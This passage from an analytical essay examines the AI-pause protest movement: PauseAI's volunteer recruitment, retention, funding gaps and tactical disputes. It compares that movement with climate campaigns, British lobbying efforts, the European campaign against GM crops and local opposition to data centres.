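If a steady 200 people apply each month, the number of active volunteers eventually settles at

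active volunteers = 200 × share who start × average months they stay

| Share of applicants who start | Stay 3 months | Stay 12 months | Stay 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 240 | 480 |
| 25% | 150 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 300 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

The same flow of applicants could therefore sustain a few dozen volunteers or a few thousand. Doubling the time people stay adds as many volunteers as doubling the number who apply, and it needs no publicity. PauseAI can't yet say where it falls in this table. In mid-2026 it was still setting up a database of contacts and responses, which should eventually let it work out both numbers.

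Some applicants leave before they begin because nobody has time for them. Suppose, as a guess, that each one needs three hours of attention, including a call, some follow-up and company at a first meeting. Two hundred applicants a month would then need 600 hours, or about four full-time staff. If PauseAI used onboarding volunteers who each gave two to five hours a week, it would need between 28 and 69 of them. This rough estimate makes it easy to believe da Rui and Fournes when they write that newcomers arrive faster than the federation can take them in.

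When a chapter closes because one or two people get busy, the movement loses the chapter's other members too. Such chapters resemble Han's lone wolves, and a movement with few volunteers can hardly avoid having some. A hard-working founder may make the problem worse, because other members have little reason to learn a job that somebody is already doing well.

Burnout is harder to document, because none of the groups seems to have surveyed its volunteers about it and exhausted people tend to leave quietly. But the risk is clear, as several of PauseAI's most active people have worked full-time without pay on a problem they believe could kill everyone. In December 2025, PauseAI was trying to raise €21,000 for ten volunteer stipends for the coming year, or €175 a month each. That might cover travel and some food, but not rent. PauseAI also gives small grants to volunteers who want to organise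 events or make content.

The Australian chapter has found simpler ways to make the work bearable. After a first meeting with a politician, volunteers can talk it over with someone more experienced, and those who don't feel up to a meeting can send someone else. A volunteer in Tasmania wrote one letter to their MP, was offered a meeting and asked a colleague to go instead. People who hate meetings can still be useful this way, and they have less reason to quit.

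### Disputes over tactics

PauseAI lost StopAI's two founders because it refused to allow illegal action, but that rule reassures a much larger number of cautious people. The two groups moved further apart in 2025. In February, a StopAI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. In November, StopAI alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. StopAI denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with StopAI since StopAI was founded.

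PauseAI and PauseAI US disagree more quietly, but their shared name makes it hard to separate their reputations. Several people commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post wanted to discuss Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, although the post's opening lines exclude her organisation. One, davekasten, accused her of repeated personal attacks on him and others in AI safety, and complained that neither organisation had been willing to oppose them. He said he would give money to neither, though he had told some people that PauseAI US suits their values. Another commenter found much of the content of Elmore's posts on X appealing. Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended her for confronting people who work at AI companies.

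Elmore's bluntness probably attracts some volunteers and repels others, and those it attracts may be the people a protest group wants. Some of the harm falls on people who had no say in it. A third commenter pointed out that each of the two organisations will get credit and blame for what the other does, whatever disclaimers they publish. When someone asked why the organisations were separate, da Rui left the answer to Fournes, who was on leave.

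### Did the money run out?

In mid-2026, PauseAI had enough money to last until October. A commenter asked how it was telling the chapter organisers who relied on it. PauseAI replied that it had just heard of a significant donation that should add two months, which would extend its funding to about December. It said that if money did run low, it would go back to being run by volunteers.

PauseAI does not appear to have announced since then whether it has closed the gap. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that its British chapter brought hundreds of people onto the streets of London in late November. But the chapters now raise their own funds, so the march is poor evidence about the international organisation. PauseAI UK had faced its own funding deadline earlier. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether it really had a month to find £25,000,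 and advised saying so more prominently because the post mentioned it only near the end.

The shortage evidently continued for the movement as a whole. In late November, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates, who founded one such group, Humans in Control, warns that groups can get so used to scarcity that they fail to act even when they have the chance.

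### Money or willingness?

Da Rui and Fournes insist that their limit is funding, not a shortage of willing people. The 200 applicants a month support this, as does the work needed to welcome so many. But applying takes little effort, and the claim would be stronger if PauseAI could show that chapters keep more of their applicants after hiring an organiser. The French chapter has staff and is growing quickly, but that may be partly because it had Fournes. PauseAI Australia says its volunteers would carry on if the international organisation stopped, so at least a small chapter can survive on volunteers alone.

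A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, doubts that money explains everything. He thinks PauseAI is well worth funding and credits it with improving the French debate. But he points out that the Future of Life Institute won far more support for a similar demand, and that survey respondents support a slowdown but don't seem to want to associate with PauseAI. PauseAI replied that he was confusing low reach with low reputation. The institute spent $17 million in 2024, many times what PauseAI has ever spent. PauseAI also conceded that some prominent researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance from it to protect a position in the middle.

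Another commenter likes PauseAI's strategy but hasn't donated, because the most advanced AI comes from the United States and China and PauseAI works in neither. He guessed that a treaty would be about three times as likely to go through if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers answered that they can't lobby Congress, and that countries on good terms with both powers might offer them a way out of the race.

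These comments suggest that the limits on funding and willingness overlap. Donors and famous supporters hold back for reasons of strategy and reputation, and some potential volunteers presumably do too. More money would pay for more welcome calls, which PauseAI could almost certainly use. It is much less certain to produce the "large, aligned and effective movement" that Fournes expects within two years of a tenfold increase in resources. He puts the chance at more than 80 per cent, without any retention figures to base it on.

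### Marching with people who have other worries

Working with groups that care about present-day harms can bring in people who would never respond to warnings about extinction. The London march of February 2026 was PauseAI's largest, and half of the people there came with Pull the Plug. The French chapter's campaign on jobs attracted six partner organisations and led to demonstrations in three cities. Joint events also cost each group less to run and are safer to attend.

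Alliances run into trouble when the partners have to agree on what to say. A supporter who went on the London march, and who favours such alliances, complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. This person also disputes da Rui and Fournes's claim that people at the closing assembly came to support a pause by themselves. By this account, they sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. If that's right, the march drew a crowd but did little to persuade people, at least in one afternoon.

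PauseAI is also wary of looking like a movement against technology. Da Rui and Fournes list this among the ways they could fail, and they watch for supporters describing themselves in anti-technology terms as a warning sign. When Transformer called the AI protest groups "anti-AI", PauseAI members objected in the comments that many of them are gadget lovers and techno-optimists, and Transformer amended the article. Techno-optimists and people who hate AI, such as an illustrator who has lost work to it, may feel out of place in each other's company.

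Organisations can sign a statement together more easily than they can march together, because signing doesn't require them to share a stage or agree on a slogan. ControlAI and PauseAI both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

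A national walkout on 20 October 2026 included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, where activists demanded a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners in the coalition behind it, including Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control, the union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Women's March. Groups like these already have members and experienced organisers, which the pause groups have spent three years trying to build up.

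PauseAI and PauseAI US are not on the list of partners. Neither seems to have explained why, and perhaps nobody asked them. PauseAI tries to stay non-partisan, which would be difficult in a coalition of mostly progressive groups. Republicans who want a pause might stay away from the coalition's rallies, and a Republican senator could more easily ignore them. But the coalition's nurses and climate campaigners already know how to run a picket line or a phone bank. None of the groups has reported how many people joined a pause group after first coming to a joint event, or how many of its own members the alliances have put off.

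## How AI risk compares with climate, GM crops and data centres

By January 2026, about one adult in 11,000 in Britain and the United States had written to a lawmaker through ControlAI. Whether that is unusually low depends on how many people act on other issues. The best figures are for climate change, because Yale University and George Mason University have surveyed Americans about it regularly since 2008.

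### What people do about the climate

In April 2026, 10 per cent of 930 registered voters surveyed said they had contacted a government official in the past year to urge action on global warming, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a report by the climate communication centres at Yale and George Mason. Two per cent, only about 20 people, said they were taking part in a campaign to convince elected officials to act.

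Figures for other actions are older. *The attitude-behavior gap on climate action* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2024) combines six surveys from 2021 to 2023, covering 6,190 adults in total. It compares what people had done in the past year with what they said they would do if someone they liked and respected asked them to.

| Action on global warming | Definitely or probably would | Did it in the past year | People who did it per 100 willing |
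|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a petition | 51% | 16% | 31 |
| Gave money to an organisation | 31% | 13% | 42 |
| Contacted officials | 28% | 8% | 29 |
| Volunteered for an organisation | 29% | 6% | 21 |

The last column is approximate because some people who acted may not have said they were willing to do so again. But a gap between willingness and action is normal, even for an issue that people have campaigned on for decades.

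These figures are probably too high. In the survey by Moses and colleagues, 22 per cent of American adults had contacted a member of Congress about any issue in the past year. It seems unlikely that almost half as many wrote to an official about global warming alone, even including governors and mayors. The volunteering figure looks doubtful too, though it may include non-political work such as planting trees. Only 3 per cent of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had worked or volunteered for a party, candidate or campaign in the past 12 months, and for most of them that period included the 2024 presidential election.

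The ControlAI figure, by contrast, is too low, because it covers only one organisation's tools. To allow generously for both problems, suppose only a tenth of the people who say they contacted an official about the climate really did, or 1 per cent of voters. Suppose also that ten times as many people wrote about AI risk as used ControlAI's tools, or one adult in 1,100. The climate rate would still be 11 times as high. So the rate of action on AI risk does seem low, probably by a wide margin.

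Differences in opinion can't explain much of this. In April, 58 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who support action on global warming, and 49 per cent thought it should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. The autumn figures for AI were 71 per cent for candidates who support stricter guardrails and about 40 per cent for making new AI laws a high priority. The questions differ, but support for action on the two issues is clearly in the same range.

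How highly voters rank an issue doesn't explain much of the political action on it. *Climate Change in the American Mind*, from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, found that only 1 per cent of voters chose global warming as their single most important issue in November 2025, and that it ranked 17th out of 25 issues. An issue can decide very few votes and still lead millions of people to write, donate or volunteer, because a minority cares about it a great deal.

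Climate activism also shows that action doesn't necessarily grow as a movement gets older. Yale and George Mason University's *Americans' Actions to Limit Global Warming* found that in November 2013, 13 per cent of Americans said they had contacted an official about global warming in the past year, and 29 per cent were willing to join a campaign. In April 2026, slightly fewer had contacted an official and about as many were willing to join a campaign. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 21 per cent of Americans had protested, volunteered, donated or contacted an official about the climate in the past year, down from 24 per cent two years earlier. If AI campaigns get 10 per cent of the public to act, the share may stay at that level.

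### Why some worried people act

The two universities also sort Americans into six groups by their views on global warming. The most worried group, the Alarmed, is the closest match for people who fear that AI could end humanity. Doherty (2014) writes that most of the Alarmed take no public action, such as contacting officials in support of emissions cuts.

Other groups of worried people are more active than average, but most of them do not act either. In the April survey, 23 per cent of liberal Democrats had contacted an official, compared with 2 per cent of conservative Republicans. According to Climate Advocacy Lab, 46 per cent of people who had experienced some distress about the climate had signed a petition and 19 per cent had volunteered, compared with 10 and 2 per cent of everyone else.

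Doherty surveyed 702 Alarmed people in Vermont to find out what separated those who acted from those who didn't. Those who acted were more likely to feel capable of acting, to think that their own and collective efforts made a difference, and to believe that others were taking part. Together with people's values, these beliefs accounted for 36 to 64 per cent of the variation in voting, donating, volunteering, contacting officials and protesting.

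The surveys from 2021 to 2023 give a similar picture for the whole country. Thirty per cent of adults said they would definitely do at least one of the four actions in the table above, and half of those had done one in the past year. The two halves differed most in their social lives:

| | Definitely willing and had acted | Definitely willing but had not acted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss global warming with family and friends | 78% | 50% | 28 points |
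| Family and friends make an effort to reduce it | 73% | 46% | 27 points |
| Hear other people talk about it | 52% | 29% | 23 points |
| Confident that people like them can affect federal policy | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Confident that people like them can affect corporations | 62% | 55% | 7 points |

The social gaps are about two to four times as large as the gaps in confidence. Someone who is willing to act on AI risk but knows nobody else who worries about it resembles the people in the middle column. But both studies were surveys rather than experiments, so they can't show whether the beliefs or the actions came first. People who join a campaign also make friends there who talk about the subject.

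Experiments can separate cause from effect, but they tend to measure small acts. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate action, with 7,624 participants. Those that emphasised social relevance did most to get people to share news articles. This result fits the surveys, but sharing an article is a much smaller act than volunteering.

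Telling people how many others are acting could make them less likely to act. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, describes surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. People often underestimated how many others supported climate action, but they overestimated how much others were doing about it. Correcting the second mistake would mean telling people that fewer of their neighbours act than they had thought. This problem is worse for an AI campaign. It can truthfully say that most people are worried, but adding that one in 11,000 has written through its website would give the rest a reason not to write.

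Asking people is a safer approach. In May 2025, 80 per cent of American voters said nobody had ever asked them to contact an elected official about global warming, according to Yale Program on Climate Change Communication (2025). This was the most common of the several reasons respondents could give for not doing so. Sixty-seven per cent said it would make no difference, 63 per cent that they were not activists, and 62 per cent that they didn't know which official to contact, a problem a contact form solves in seconds. If four in five voters have never been asked to contact an official about the climate, after decades of campaigns by large organisations, the share who have never been asked to do so about AI risk must be close to 100 per cent.

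### Eight British campaigns

Other organisations' own counts are more directly comparable with ControlAI's figures, which are also self-reported. lgonza and a co-author, who both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, compare ControlAI's work with British lawmakers to eight other British campaigns. They mainly count the politicians who signed up, but for some campaigns they also report how many members of the public took part.

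| Campaign | Members of the public | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005–2008), for a climate change law | About 200,000 wrote to their MPs | 120–150 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (from 2023) | 223,737 pledges to vote with the climate in mind; 2,500 trained volunteers; 10,315 emails to candidates | 300–500 or more |
| Zero Hour (from 2020), for a climate and nature bill | 75,523 registered supporters | About 15, mostly voluntary |
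| ControlAI in Britain (from December 2024) | About 50,000 subscribers; just over 10,000 emails | 9–15, including staff working on other countries |

The Big Ask is the hardest campaign to match. About one British adult in 240 wrote a letter for it, while at most one adult in 5,500 sent one of ControlAI's emails. But the Big Ask ran for three and a half years, and ControlAI's count covers only 16 months. Per year, the Big Ask had about 57,000 letter-writers and ControlAI had about 7,500 emails, a ratio of roughly eight to one.

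Much of the remaining difference comes from the size of the organisations. Friends of the Earth had about ten times as many staff as ControlAI, and more than 100 other organisations joined its coalition. Each year, the Big Ask produced between 380 and 480 letter-writers per Friends of the Earth employee, while ControlAI's campaign produced between 500 and 830 emails per employee. This comparison favours ControlAI, because its emails take less effort than letters and one person can send several. Many of Friends of the Earth's staff must also have been working on other subjects. Nothing in these figures suggests that people contacted by an AI campaign respond less than people contacted by a climate campaign, but there are far fewer AI campaigners to contact them.

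Greenpeace's campaign also drew far more pledges than active supporters. It had one trained volunteer for every 89 pledges and one email to a candidate for every 22, whereas ControlAI's British subscribers have sent one email for every five people on the list. Greenpeace mainly wanted votes, so it may not have asked most of its pledgers to write. Even so, it has hundreds of staff, and its campaign produced only about as many emails as ControlAI's. The volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors and made 14,000 phone calls, so most of the 223,737 pledges must have come in another way, presumably online. A pledge that takes seconds tends to attract many people, few of whom do anything more.

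Zero Hour's count of 75,523 supporters is also limited evidence of political action. All of them registered, but the comparison doesn't include how many did more.

ControlAI has gained politicians' signatures about twice as fast as Zero Hour. It gained 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year, while Zero Hour gained 246 in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. lgonza concludes that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient of its kind in recent British history. That may be right, but a signature is a bigger commitment in some campaigns than in others. The Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. The government announced its climate bill 18 months after that campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Signing ControlAI's statement is a bigger commitment, but no law has followed.

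The eight campaigns are also a poor sample of what campaigns usually achieve, because lgonza chose well-known and relatively successful ones. Each started with an issue that people already recognised. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which got 1,152 councillors to sign a pledge in two months, had been organising for about 40 years and could draw on more than 300,000 marchers in London, at least 600 times as many people as attended the largest AI protest. A fairer test would compare the AI groups with other movements two or three years after they began, including those that failed.

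### How a small movement stopped GM crops

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe is the best evidence that a movement can win without large numbers. By 1996, companies such as Monsanto had developed crops with altered genes, for example to survive weedkiller, and were ready to sell them in Europe. Within three years, European governments had stopped approving new GM crops.

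There is no reliable count of how many people took part in protests against GM crops, but marches of tens of thousands don't seem to have played any role in the late 1990s. The protests reported in the news were small and odd. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices, and others stripped naked at the World Food Summit. Some destroyed trial crops, often secretly and at night. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer get approved.

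Events helped the activists. In March 1996, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef, and the first shipments of GM crops arrived that year. News of Dolly the cloned sheep followed in February 1997. These events made people suspicious of what scientists and officials told them about food, though none of them showed that GM food was dangerous. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

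Campaigners then concentrated on supermarkets. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and most of its large competitors followed within about a year. Meanwhile, several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any more, which was enough to block new approvals across the EU for several years. The effect has lasted, with European farmers growing GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

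Campaigners against AI can take some encouragement from the success of the campaign against GM crops. Like GM crops, AI is a new and profitable technology with powerful companies behind it, and the public is worried about it. A few hundred marchers might be enough if somebody with power is already nervous. The scientific consensus is that the GM foods on sale are as safe as other food, so the campaign's success shows how protest can work but is not evidence of whether the protesters are right.

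AI differs from GM crops in several ways that mattered to the outcome of the GM campaign. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost, because ordinary soya was available and shoppers had gained almost nothing from GM soya. Many people and businesses find AI useful and would miss it. A pause on building more powerful systems would let them keep the ones they have, but campaigners would have to explain that. There is also no company between OpenAI and its customers that, like a supermarket, has a reason to refuse the product.

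Opponents of GM crops also had better political openings than people worried about AI have now. Green parties sat in several European governments, and a handful of countries could hold up a decision for the whole EU. In the United States, where much of the most advanced AI comes from, a minority of senators can block a law to restrict it. Governments also saw little military value in GM crops, and France could ban one without needing China to do the same. They are much more likely to fear losing a race to build powerful AI.

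Alarming events have also affected opinion of AI and GM food differently so far. American opinion of AI was no worse after the Hugging Face hack than before it. European opinion on GM food changed over three years, though, so it may be too early to tell whether the hack will affect opinion of AI.

### The data centre down the road

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, is the form of AI protest that most resembles an ordinary local campaign. In the April survey by Yale and George Mason, 58 per cent of registered voters opposed building one in their area and 15 per cent were in favour. Opposition crosses party lines more than climate activism does, with majorities of both liberal Democrats (74 per cent) and conservative Republicans (53 per cent) against a local data centre. Annenberg's surveys found that opposition was growing.

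People also seem readier to act on data centres than on AI risk. The small-town petition in Pennsylvania gathered nearly three times as many signatures as the Resistbot petition for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which anyone in the country could sign. Tallies of blocked or delayed projects are a weaker guide to how many people take part. A developer may withdraw because 500 residents filled a hall, because one neighbour sued or because the grid had no spare power, and whoever keeps the tally must decide which of these to count as a victory for the protesters.

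The four steps from agreement to action help explain why a local campaign draws more people. Take a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults where 58 per cent oppose a data centre. Word gets around, so 80 per cent of the opponents hear about the council meeting. One in ten of those is willing to go, and half of the willing turn up:

0.58 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.023, or about 230 people

Now suppose a national group calls a march for a pause in AI development. Thirty per cent of the public agree, but the group can reach only 1 per cent of them. Keep the last two steps the same:

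0.30 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.00015, or one or two people per 10,000

The town's rate is about 155 times as high, even though its residents are no braver and no less busy. The difference in agreement accounts for a factor of about two, and the difference in reach for a factor of 80. All the shares except the 58 and 30 per cent are invented, but they show how much a difference in reach alone can change the rate.

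The last two steps probably favour the town as well. The meeting is a short drive away, and neighbours will notice who came. A council with seven members may change its mind after hearing from 50 voters, so each person's chance of making a difference (p in Olson's calculation) is far greater than in a campaign for a treaty. In the April survey, 46 per cent of voters were at least moderately confident that people like them could affect what their local government does about global warming, compared with 37 per cent for the federal government. More said they would go to a neighbourhood meeting about it (38 per cent) than would write to or phone an official (31 per cent), even though a meeting takes up an evening.

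The harm from data centres is also easy to picture. In the survey, 60 per cent of voters expected a local data centre to raise their electricity bills, and 40 per cent expected a large rise. Residents can see the building site and read the bill. They can't observe superintelligence in the same way, and those who believe it is dangerous still have to work out which official could do anything about it.

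For the same reasons, a crowd at a data centre planning meeting is not evidence of action on extinction risk. Most residents will be satisfied if the developer builds in the next county, but the same AI system will then run there. In the April survey, 74 per cent of voters supported making new data centres offset their electricity use by insulating local homes and fitting them with solar panels. That would address complaints about bills but not the danger of losing control of AI.

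Some opponents of data centres surely worry about extinction, and enough local refusals could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, whatever the residents' motives. A pollster could find out how many opponents share the pause groups' aims by asking whether they would object just as strongly to the same data centre in another state, since people who fear what the AI might do have no reason to care where the computers are.
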